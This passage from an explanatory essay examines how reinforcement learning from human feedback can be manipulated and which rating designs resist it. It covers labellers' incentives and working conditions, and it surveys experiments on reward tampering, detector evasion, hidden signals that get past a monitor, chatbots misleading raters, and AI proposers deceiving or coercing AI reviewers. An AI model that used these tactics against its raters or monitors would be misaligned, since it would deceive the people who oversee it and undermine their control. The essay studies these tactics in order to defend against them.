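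Buterin also considers requiring voters to put down a deposit, which they lose if they end up in a narrow minority. The bribe would then have to exceed the deposit plus the reward. This may suit cryptocurrency investors, but it is hard to imagine asking labellers who earn a few dollars an hour to risk their savings on a comparison. In another defence, just under half the voters choose A to collect the bribe, while the rest choose B so that A loses. But voting for A pays more, so B voters have a reason to switch, and the plan tends to fail.

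He adds that such systems might survive in practice if enough people are honest. Bitcoin's method of agreeing on transactions has a similar flaw in theory but had survived.

### Labellers who want to change the model

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labellers may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Paying for effort helps with inattention, but it does little to stop a labeller who reads every answer carefully and then misreports their preferences to make the finished model share their politics.

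Suppose five labellers' honest scores for some feature of a model's answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the company trains the model towards the mean, 5. The last labeller can raise the mean to 5.4 by reporting 10 instead of 8. If the scale allowed it, a report of 23 would raise the mean to 8. But if the company uses the median (the middle score), the result stays at 5 however much that labeller exaggerates. They can move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would push the model further from the 8 they want.

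A method is strategyproof if no labeller can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof. In one example, the first labeller cares only about one quality of the answers, here called brevity, and the second only about another, here called warmth. The model can learn a balanced style, with ½ a point of each, or a curt style, with ¾ of a point of brevity and no warmth.

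| | Balanced style | Curt style |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second labeller's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first labeller gets the curt style by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity. They gain a quarter of a point, and the second labeller loses half a point. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, one strategic labeller can make the result of such a method almost arbitrarily bad.

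That method estimates a separate reward for each labeller and adds them up, which lets one person exaggerate. The standard method pools everyone's votes, so a labeller who slightly prefers an answer can at most vote for it every time. If 100 labellers each choose praise 60% of the time and one of them starts choosing it always, the overall share rises to 60.4% and the reward for praise rises from 0.41 to 0.42. If ten do so, the reward rises to 0.58. A lone activist therefore has little influence over a large pool, but an organised group can have a lot.

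A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, any strategyproof method can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, or 10% for ten labellers. They treat RLHF as an election and use a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may disagree with everyone else, and the two options may be useless to every voter. Labellers who mostly agree would lose much less.

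To avoid that result, the researchers assume that the model's features can be set independently, so that making it warmer, for instance, never requires making it less brief. Their method estimates each labeller's reward, takes the median for each feature separately, and chooses the model that does best under cautious estimates. A labeller can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is now the number of comparisons each labeller makes.

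The method also needs a lot of data. With d features, its distance from the best possible model is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the company doubles the number of labellers, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from increasing, so the company has to buy eight times as many comparisons in total. The results are purely theoretical and assume the company already knows which features matter to labellers.

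A median also ignores how strongly people feel. If three labellers give a joke 1 point and two, who find it deeply offensive, give it −10, the mean is −3.4 but the median is 1, so a model trained on the median would tell the joke.

Using the median helps against manipulation by a model if only a few labellers are susceptible. In the first example, bribing one of the five labellers could not raise the result above 6. The median doesn't help if the model influences every labeller slightly. If praise adds 0.4 to every labeller's score, the mean and the median both rise from 5 to 5.4.

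## What labellers report about their work

Many labellers say they don't know how their employer measures and rewards their work, although the models of pay assume that they do. They describe guidelines that change halfway through a project, and say they might lose the job over quality scores that nobody explains.

Outsiders can check little of what labellers report about their work. Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that labellers often have to sign confidentiality agreements and that job listings often omit the client's name. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) spoke to a worker at Sama, a contractor in Nairobi that supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems. The worker said that after a newspaper exposed what Meta's smart glasses were recording, managers looked for the leak and told staff, "if we find you, we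 are going to deal with you". People who talk to reporters despite such warnings may have worse experiences than most labellers, or may already have lost the work.

The fullest survey is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America's branch for Google workers and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. The union campaigns for these workers, and people with complaints may have been keener to answer. The sample also isn't limited to RLHF, since one interviewee, for example, rates Google search results.

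### Pay and unpaid hours

Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors who evaluate AI answers, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania, and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. These figures come from Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which summarises an essay in the magazine Rest of World by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has interviewed data workers for six years.

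In *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, Cook describes the doctors and the Tagalog speakers as doing the same work. But a medical degree accounts for some of the pay gap, so the comparison doesn't show how much of it is due to country. The rates are also maximums. One listing on Outlier's own site starts at $39 an hour, and another has a maximum of $50.

Mercor, a competitor, told CBS News that the jobs it recruits for pay $105 an hour on average (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*). It advertised $50 for generalists and up to $350 for experts in psychiatry. The median in the union's survey was $15. Both figures can be correct, because Mercor recruits many professionals and a few very high rates raise an average more than a median.

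Hourly rates also leave out unpaid time. In the union's survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they earned anything while no tasks were available. A British worker in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training in three months, which took his earnings below the minimum wage.

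| Worker | Stated rate | Unpaid time | Pay per hour including unpaid time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American at the survey's medians (29 paid hours a week) | $15 | 3 hours of waiting a week | $13.59 |
| The same worker | $15 | 8 hours of waiting a week | $11.76 |
| British AI trainer | $15 | 12 hours of training for 36 paid hours | $11.25 |

Pay is far lower elsewhere. Dias puts the average in Brazil at under $2 an hour. A student in Cameroon told la diaria (*El costo oculto de la IA en Camerún*, 2026) that he might earn 500 CFA francs, about €0.76, for four hours on Remotasks, another Scale AI platform. He outlines cars and pedestrians in pictures rather than rating answers. In *Uninvited Protagonists*, a study of data workers in Latin America, Cierpe and Tubaro (2025) attribute low pay partly to competition across borders.

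None of these sources measures how pay affects ratings. A low wage makes a labeller cheaper to bribe, though it doesn't in itself make them prefer one answer to another. At the Cameroonian student's rate, 20 hours a week would bring in about €200 a year. A labeller on that wage with a 5% chance of getting caught and losing a year's income would have an expected loss of about €10, compared with $100 in the earlier example of a job worth $2,000. A real $20 gift card might then be tempting, although an empty promise from a chatbot would still be worth almost nothing. The student is afraid of losing the work because he has few alternatives, so the loss may matter more to him than the income alone.

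### Less time for each task

More than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for each task said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. Posada cites the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 workers. Almost all told him that, as projects went on, the demands grew while the time per task and the pay fell.

A freelance communications expert gave Bianet a similar account. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she earned nothing for tasks that ran over. The number of workers on the project also tripled. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but in her final two weeks she found only three hours of work in total, because other workers claimed new tasks within seconds.

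A labeller whose pay stops at the time limit can cut the task short or finish it for free. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a television producer, turned off his time-tracking software while he read the instructions and whenever he went over the limit. Shorter limits therefore don't always produce worse ratings, since some labellers work the extra time unpaid.

When labellers skip part of their work, they are likely to start with steps that leave no trace. A supervisor can see that a written explanation is missing but can't easily see that the labeller never looked up a citation. This would help answers that contain invented evidence more than answers with obvious faults. This is an inference from how the work is organised. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators a time limit but didn't vary it to test this.

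Pay can fall even when the task barely changes. Mercor ended a project for Meta called Musen, which had employed about 5,000 people at its peak, and invited workers to a nearly identical one called Nova. The hourly rate fell 24%, from $21 to $16. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, Mercor said in its offer email that the difference was due to "steadier task volumes" and a higher limit on hours. The workers tagged videos rather than comparing answers, but a similar cut on a rating project could drive away experienced labellers, who are most likely to recognise a trick they have seen before.

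Labellers may also have to judge answers they don't understand. In the union's survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, though this could mean training in the rating guidelines as well as in the subject. But a labeller who can't assess an answer's content has little to judge it by except tone, length and apparent confidence. Workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the errors in assertive answers, even on fairly ordinary topics.

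The shortage of work may make this worse, because a labeller who has waited hours for a task has a reason to accept one they should decline. *I Work in Hollywood* describes a project that was planned for 20 hours a week over two months but ended without notice after the writer had got about 20 hours of work in all.

### Closed accounts and withheld pay

Outlier can, under its terms, withhold payments while it investigates a task and keep "some or all amounts accrued" if it decides the worker broke the rules. It can also close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. Posada found the same wording on account closure in Remotasks' 2021 terms.

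In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe, who trains language models for a living, describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier. Outlier notified him that it had deactivated his account and could not give details of the violation. He said that AI bots answered all his messages to the company, usually within a minute. This is one secondhand account, but it is consistent with the terms.

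Workers on the project described by the Bianet interviewee worried openly that a single poorly rated task could get them removed. If a labeller values an account at $2,000, and voting against what the reviewer expects raises the chance of losing it by one percentage point, then an honest vote of that kind costs $20 on average, which is more than most comparisons pay. The labeller does better to guess the reviewer's opinion. If the reviewer likes confident answers, this adds to the bias towards confidence, even when the labeller isn't fooled by the confident tone.

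Strict enforcement makes labellers less willing to take a bribe, because they have more to lose. But it could also make a false threat more believable. Labellers who know that the company closes accounts without explanation, and are used to its automated messages, have less reason to doubt a suspension warning in a model's answer. Cotra's fictional Alex used a fake attention check in much the same way. None of the workers interviewed describes receiving such a message from a model.

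The platforms have reasons to police accounts, because people buy and sell them. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters posed as buyers and sellers of European Outlier accounts. One dealer said he received ten false accounts a day, and the chat group where he operated had about 1,000 members. Another offered an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. Dealers may exaggerate, but the trade means that the person rating an answer may not have the qualifications or native language listed on the account. It also weakens the threat of closing an account, because a dismissed labeller can buy another.

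Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims in California over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. As of 17 November 2026, the judge had not ruled on final approval of the settlement. A lawsuit in Texas accuses Mercor of wrongly treating professionals as contractors while it sets their rates, controls their hours and deducts time before paying them. Mercor asked the court to send the case to individual arbitration.

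Mercor responds that contractors choose when and how much they work. Its spokesperson told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job but had taken project work. This is a fair answer to complaints about projects ending, since AI companies often change their minds about what data they need, but it doesn't explain why labellers are given less time for the same task.

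Some workers are content with the work. A screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week on Mercor projects told CBS News that she enjoys seeing the models improve, and compared it to teaching a student. An anaesthesiologist said that experts like him were needed to stop models from presenting falsehoods as facts. Labellers who want the models to improve have a reason to be careful however they are paid.

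### Tasks that pay when the model fails

AI companies learn little from questions their models already answer well, so they pay people to find questions the models get wrong. The friend in circe's essay proposed mathematics questions, each with a single final answer, and the model tried to write out reasoning that led to that answer. He marked the first wrong line and corrected it, and the model continued from there. If the model succeeded quickly, the platform considered the question too easy and paid him nothing.

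Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each question and answer. Writing questions paid $50 an hour, but half of his tasks were reviews, which paid $25 an hour. If both kinds of task took equal time, he would have averaged $37.50 an hour, or less after accounting for the questions that earned nothing.

Suppose an honest question takes an hour to write, beats the model 40% of the time, and earns the labeller $20 on average. If the labeller instead supplies a wrong final answer and reviewers miss it half the time, the average rises to $25, and the question probably takes less than an hour to write. A labeller could also write a trick question with two reasonable readings, or mark a correct line of reasoning as wrong. An ambiguous question is safer than a false answer because the labeller can defend it if challenged. This is not an accusation against the friend, who enjoyed looking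 for questions that would beat the model.

Even if everyone is honest, selecting for failure concentrates mistakes. Suppose labellers submit 1,000 questions and make an honest error in the answers to 50 of them. The model will appear to fail on practically all of those 50, because it won't give the same wrong answer. It will also fail on some of the other 950, but fewer as it improves:

| Model's accuracy on the 950 sound questions | Sound questions that defeat it | Questions with wrong answers that "defeat" it | Share of selected questions with wrong answers |
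|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

A 5% error rate becomes a 72% error rate without anyone cheating. If reviewers caught 80% of the wrong answers, the 72% would fall to about 34%. But reviewers who earn half as much as question writers have less incentive to spend an hour checking a hard proof.

Something like this seems to have happened to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The organisers offered prizes for questions and accepted only those that leading models had failed. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was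 oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element, and it may not be a gas or behave like a noble gas.

FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers' later review of biology, chemistry and health questions found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Neither figure shows that anyone submitted a wrong answer on purpose.

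Humanity's Last Exam is a test set, so its errors make models look worse than they are without changing how they behave. The same errors in training data would do more harm, because a program that compared a model's answers with a wrong official answer would penalise the model for being right.

The temptation may grow as models get better. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four sets of grading criteria a week for prompts that a model failed on. By late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried.

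### Chatbots, spam and disagreement

One of Dzieza's interviewees, an expert in retail, had to write prompts that would make a model fail. Her time limit fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt they couldn't answer. Then she had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, make it sound more human. Data companies forbid this because they sell human expertise.

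It isn't clear how many labellers do the same. In the best-known measurement, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid crowd workers in 2023 to summarise medical abstracts. The researchers estimated from the workers' keystrokes and submitted text that 33–46% had used a language model. The test was small, and people have more reason to use a chatbot when writing a summary than when clicking on the better of two answers. A labeller facing two long answers on an unfamiliar subject might still paste both into a chatbot and copy its choice, in which case the employer would pay human rates for a label that reflects the chatbot's biases.

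In 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported, citing internal Scale AI documents, that contributors to a project for Google had submitted gibberish, false information and text generated by a chatbot. Scale AI disputed the article and said that it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data. A supervisor can recognise gibberish, but random clicks are harder to deal with because they look the same as considered ones.

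Employers often look at how often labellers agree with one another, but this number is hard to interpret. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the labellers who produced the training data for InstructGPT agreed about 73% of the time. That same year, Anthropic reported about 63% agreement between its researchers and its crowd workers. These figures are old, and they come from projects where the developers watched the labellers fairly closely.

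There are at least two ways to get 73%. In the coin-flip model, suppose all careful readers would choose the same answer, and each labeller reads carefully with probability η. Two labellers then agree with probability

½ + ½η²

This equals 73% when η is about 0.68, so about a third of the votes would be coin flips. Two labellers would also agree about 73% of the time if everyone read carefully but opinion on each pair split 84% to 16%, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. The company needs more careful labellers in the first case, but in the second, pressing labellers to agree would only hide a real difference of opinion.

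Higher agreement among labellers can be a bad sign, because agreement also approaches 100% if they all believe the same invented citation or all ask the same chatbot which answer to choose.

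## Tests of rating designs that resist manipulation

Better pay and better checks can make labellers more careful, but a model can still fool a careful labeller, and with enough access it might alter a score after the labeller enters it. Researchers have therefore tried changing which action a rating rewards, when the rater gives it, what the rater knows, and whether the rater is a person.

### Rating a different action from the one taken

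Suppose an office assistant can either do its work or press a button that adds 10 points to the next score its user enters. The user gives work 1 point and pressing the button 0. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score that follows an action counts towards that action, so working earns 1 and pressing earns 0 + 10 = 10. Training therefore teaches the assistant to press the button.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) propose a remedy for tampering in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the assistant draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one and asks the user to score the other, and the score counts only towards the action the user was asked about.

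| Action carried out | Score when the question is about working | Score when the question is about pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0 |
| Pressing the button | 11 | 10 |

Ordinary training compares only the top-left score with the bottom-right one. Decoupled approval compares the two columns, and working is a point ahead in both rows. Pressing the button still inflates the score, but the extra points go to whichever action the user happens to be judging. (The numbers come from the paper's smallest example, an abstract world with two states and two actions.)

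Independent draws are not quite enough for every learning method. One version in the paper uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score. Suppose the assistant presses the button 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second. In the first half, questions about working score 10 on average and questions about pressing score 9. In the second half, they score 2 and 1. Because 90% of the questions about pressing come from the first half, when scores are inflated, and 90% of the questions about working come from the second, pressing averages 8.2 over the whole run and working only 2.8.

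The solution is to give more weight to answers about actions the assistant was unlikely to ask about. The two halves then count equally, and working again scores higher, by 6 to 5. With this correction, the method favoured the honest action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none without decoupling.

Uesato and colleagues also tested an agent that collects apples in a simulated 3D building. The distance between two loose blocks represented the agent's score, so the agent could change its score by moving the blocks.

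| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of each action, without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Score kept out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows the best result one could expect, since an agent that gains nothing from the blocks will still sometimes bump into them. Most of the improvement came from judging each action on its own merits instead of adding up later rewards, and the rest came from decoupling. The detector failed because the agent learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, the agent tampered without setting the detector off.

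In this experiment, a program that already knew how to do the task supplied the approval instead of human raters, and the researchers trained each agent only twice. Their proof also requires the tampering to raise every score by the same amount. A gift that puts a labeller in a good mood might do roughly that, but a promise of $100 for approving of bribes would not, because it raises the score of one specific action.

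A rater has to read a chatbot's answer to judge it, so a lie or a bribe in the answer can influence the rater even if the chatbot never sends it to a user. Decoupled approval therefore protects the recorded score better than it protects the rater's judgement.

### Plans that pay off later

An agent that works with the same reviewer all week could do the reviewer a favour on Monday and get a better rating on Friday. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce the favour, because it credits each action with the rewards that come after it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, remove that credit:

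- Ordinary training maximises the reward now plus all expected later rewards.
- MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) maximises the reward now plus the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be.

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance. The forecast must not depend on what actually happens next, because later rewards would then affect the calculation again.

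Their simplest test takes place on a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera that watches the hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The episode is supposed to end after one box, when the camera sees it go in. The agent can cheat as follows:

1. It pushes one box in front of the camera. This earns nothing and costs a little time.
2. It pushes the other box into the hole and gets a point. The camera can't see this, so the episode continues.
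3. It pushes the first box into the hole as well and gets a second point.

If the honest route takes 10 steps and the cheating route 25 (illustrative figures), their rewards are 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. Ordinary training gives the move that blocked the camera credit for the second point. Under MONA, that move gets −0.01 plus the overseer's rating of it, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve of pushing a box somewhere else, even if they haven't spotted the trick.

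The agent trained with MONA did not learn to block the camera, while agents that took more future steps into account did. The approval again came from a program that knew the right route. When Farquhar and colleagues made this approval less accurate, they found that the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but they still found a setting at which it succeeded without cheating.

The researchers also trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to assess loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application, and a second model penalised any mention of nationality. The first model then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

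With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an English teacher with identical finances, it wrote that these figures left "very little disposable income". When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, this model's performance fell sharply. The change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

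Both models received the same feedback at each step, so this is good evidence that the difference came from how training assigned credit. It is weaker evidence about the monitor, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them and the results hardly changed. This was probably because the model tended not to mention nationality anyway.

MONA does not prevent manipulation that raises the rating immediately, such as a flattering answer, an invented citation or a bribe in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues confirm in their analysis that the agent keeps an incentive to influence whoever approves its current action. An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans whose value the overseer can't recognize. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant, and an overseer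 would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose cheating they thought developers could usually still detect and correct.

### Rating after the outcome

Someone who rates shopping advice before the product arrives is guessing how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot that gave the advice has influenced the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show the rater the consequences first. Real consequences can take months to appear and may hurt someone, so a language model simulates what the customer buys and how well it suits them. The simulation can contain mistakes, but it must not rely on the chatbot's claims about the product's quality, so that the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

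In one experiment, researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model gave all the ratings. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to customers fell. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the three televisions on offer had it, while the chatbot trained on later ratings admitted that none did.

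The researchers then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant had to find a product that met a certain requirement, asked the chatbot about it, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot both before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
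| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing counts as a benefit of 0, so on average the first chatbot's customers would have been better off buying nothing. A developer who saw only the top row would have missed this, because the two chatbots got almost the same rating when companies usually ask for one.

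This is among the better evidence for any of these designs, because real people used the chatbots and the difference was large. But the task suited the method, because whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact. A simulator may be unable to predict how a career change or a course of treatment will turn out. The outcome can also leave out something important. Buyers in the study learned whether the product met their requirement, but not whether a cheaper one would have done as well.

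Farquhar and colleagues argue against rating more capable systems in hindsight, because an agent rated on outcomes has a reason to rig them. They tested this on the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each rewritten application, then basing approval of the rewrite on that decision. The model went back to conveying nationality through its tone, because the copy responded to the tone and made the "right" decision more often.

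The two results are compatible. In the shop, the chatbot could mislead the customer but couldn't change the television, so the outcome was a fair test of its advice. The model in the loan task could partly shape the outcome by influencing the next decision-maker. Rating in hindsight is safer when the model can do little to affect the outcome except give honest advice.

A labeller who waits a week before voting will find out that a chatbot's promise of $1,000 was empty. But if an agent really can pay, or publish an attack on a reviewer, waiting gives the reviewer proof, which would make the next offer or threat more believable.

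### Raters who know more than the user

In her *Appendices*, Cotra considers training a model on conversations with people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know better score its honesty. Telling users what they want to hear would then lower its reward. Developers could extend this into a chain where 6th graders evaluate the model's conversations with 3rd graders, 9th graders evaluate its conversations with 6th graders, and so on. After enough of this training, the model might learn that someone better informed is always checking and that honesty is the safest policy.

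Cotra objects that the chain has to end. Some group will be the best-informed evaluators the company can find, and a capable model could work out roughly who they are and always behave as if they were rating it. It would stop deceiving flat-earthers but could still deceive the experts. She compares this to the Catholic Church training a model in the 1400s. Even if the era's most brilliant scholars had done all the rating, the model would have scored higher by going along with their mistakes than by correcting them.

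Better-informed raters can therefore remove much of the dishonesty, but not all of it. Most of the false approvals described earlier came from people who lacked time or expertise, and an expert with an hour to check would have caught many of them. Developers can limit the cost of expert review by sending experts only a sample of conversations.

Another option is to make the model justify its answers. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle a question with little effort. She is more doubtful about policy or economics, where the evidence is open to interpretation and people can be wrong about what counts as a good argument. She also doubted that debate could break every important question into parts that nobody would get wrong, although later debate experiments gave more encouraging results than the one available to her in 2022.

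Software can also point out errors to the rater. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticism to human reviewers' criticism 63% of the time. The critic also invented bugs, which could mislead a rater who would otherwise have been right. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and invented fewer. Tools like this are most useful when the rater can confirm the errors they report, as a programmer can by running the code.

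An expert's extra knowledge doesn't help the overseer if the expert has no reason to share it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market to forecast how well a loan decision will score. Traders might notice the hidden signal about nationality and profit by correctly predicting a high score, without telling anyone that the model had cheated.

### Hidden raters, extra raters and re-checks

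A company can hide its labellers' names, histories and individual votes from the model so that it can't identify and threaten them. This also makes it harder for the model to bribe a labeller or tailor an answer to one person's weaknesses. The employer can still see the names, which it needs to know whose work to check. Hiding this information does nothing against flattery or invented citations, which work even when the model doesn't know who the rater is.

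Asking several people to rate the same answer independently makes it harder to win by influencing just one of them. Its effect on deception depends on how many people the answer would fool. Suppose each rater has the same chance of wrongly approving an answer, and the majority decides:

| Chance that each rater is wrong | Three raters | Five raters |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
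| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Adding two raters removes most of the problem when a clumsy bribe works on one person in ten, but extra raters make things slightly worse when a falsehood fools six in ten. Six in ten is realistic for hard questions, since evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment approved 65% of the wrong answers on one task after RLHF. Even with more raters, hard questions still require some who can tell that the answer is wrong.

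An employer can also have a second person re-rate a random sample of real work. Unlike golden questions, this doesn't require the employer to know the right answers in advance. If the employer re-checks 5% of ratings and the second rater recognises a dishonest one 80% of the time, the chance of detection is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. A labeller who would lose a job worth $2,000 if caught expects to lose $80 by accepting a bribe. Checking 20% of ratings would raise the expected loss to $320.

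The best field evidence on re-checks comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. The law required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

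The auditors' reports showed only 7% of factories exceeding the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed 59%. Suspiciously many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements without warning. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

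The experiment took place in a real industry with money at stake, and random assignment of factories makes the comparison reliable. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the main result doesn't show how much the re-checks contributed alone. Re-checks may also be less reliable for chatbot answers, because a second inspector could measure the same chimney with an instrument, while a second rater can only give another opinion, which may be wrong for the same reason as the first.

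The auditors also knew what they were hiding, so the reforms are a better model for dealing with bribed labellers than with deceived ones.

### AI graders under pressure

An AI grader doesn't have a family to worry about or rent to pay, so one might expect it to be immune to threats. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested this by having one AI model try to get a bad proposal past another. They used three kinds of review:

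- A compliance reviewer checked new software features against a data-protection policy. One feature scored employees on their Slack activity for use in performance reviews, without the required impact assessment.
- A code reviewer checked a program that was about to go into use. One version generated login tokens that an attacker could often reproduce.
- A methodology reviewer checked a scientific report against the plan its authors had registered. The report left out a required analysis and claimed to have followed the plan exactly.

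Every proposal contained a good reason to reject it, and the reviewer had the documents or tools to find that reason. Six models took turns as the proposer and three as the reviewer. In the comparison runs, the proposer presented its case neutrally and accepted the reviewer's first decision. In the other runs, the researchers told the proposer to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion, and it could keep trying after a rejection until each side had sent four messages.

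In the coercion tests, the proposer also had tools that could do harm within the simulation. In the data-protection case, it could put a complaint on the reviewer's performance record or report the human project lead to the personnel department. The reviewer received an alert when this happened, so it could see that the proposer was able to carry out its threats.

| Instruction to the proposer | Change in approval, all runs | Change in approval, runs where the proposer used the method as instructed |
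|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +18.9 points | +17.7 points |
| Deceive | +31.2 points | +35.5 points |
| Coerce | +5.7 points | +15.0 points |

The two figures for coercion differ partly because some proposers refused to coerce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its runs. But the right-hand column compares selected runs, which can exaggerate the effect. Smith and colleagues used another method to correct for this and estimated the effect at between 6 and 10 points. Across all runs, the instruction to coerce raised approval by 13.9 points in code review and 8.6 in methodology review, but had no detectable effect in data protection.

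Even these modest increases may not be due to the threats. Proposers that threatened the reviewer in nearly every run did no better than one that almost never did:

| Proposer told to coerce | Runs with a threat | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | almost none | 18% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | all | 13% |
| Grok 4.20 | all | 12% |

The models differ in skill, so the table can't show what Kimi would have achieved without threats. But nearly all of the 943 approvals that followed a threat came in the reviewer's first reply or after the proposer had argued its case, and 42% of the coercion runs contained a false claim. The arguments and false claims could account for much of the success.

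The reviewers' messages support the same conclusion. When they rejected a proposal after a threat, they identified the coercion in 80% of cases and said it had no bearing on their assessment in 77%. They did so even when refusal put the named person at risk. None of them rejected a proposal because of the threat, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 added in 13% of its rejections that giving in would be a failure in its own right. When reviewers approved a proposal, they sometimes mentioned the threats but never gave them as a reason.

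That last finding is less reassuring than the others. A person who gives in to a threat may prefer to cite a respectable argument, and Smith and colleagues point out that the reviewer could have used the proposer's arguments as the same kind of excuse. A model's stated reasons also may not match what caused its decision. A cleaner test would keep the arguments identical and add the threat in only half of the runs.

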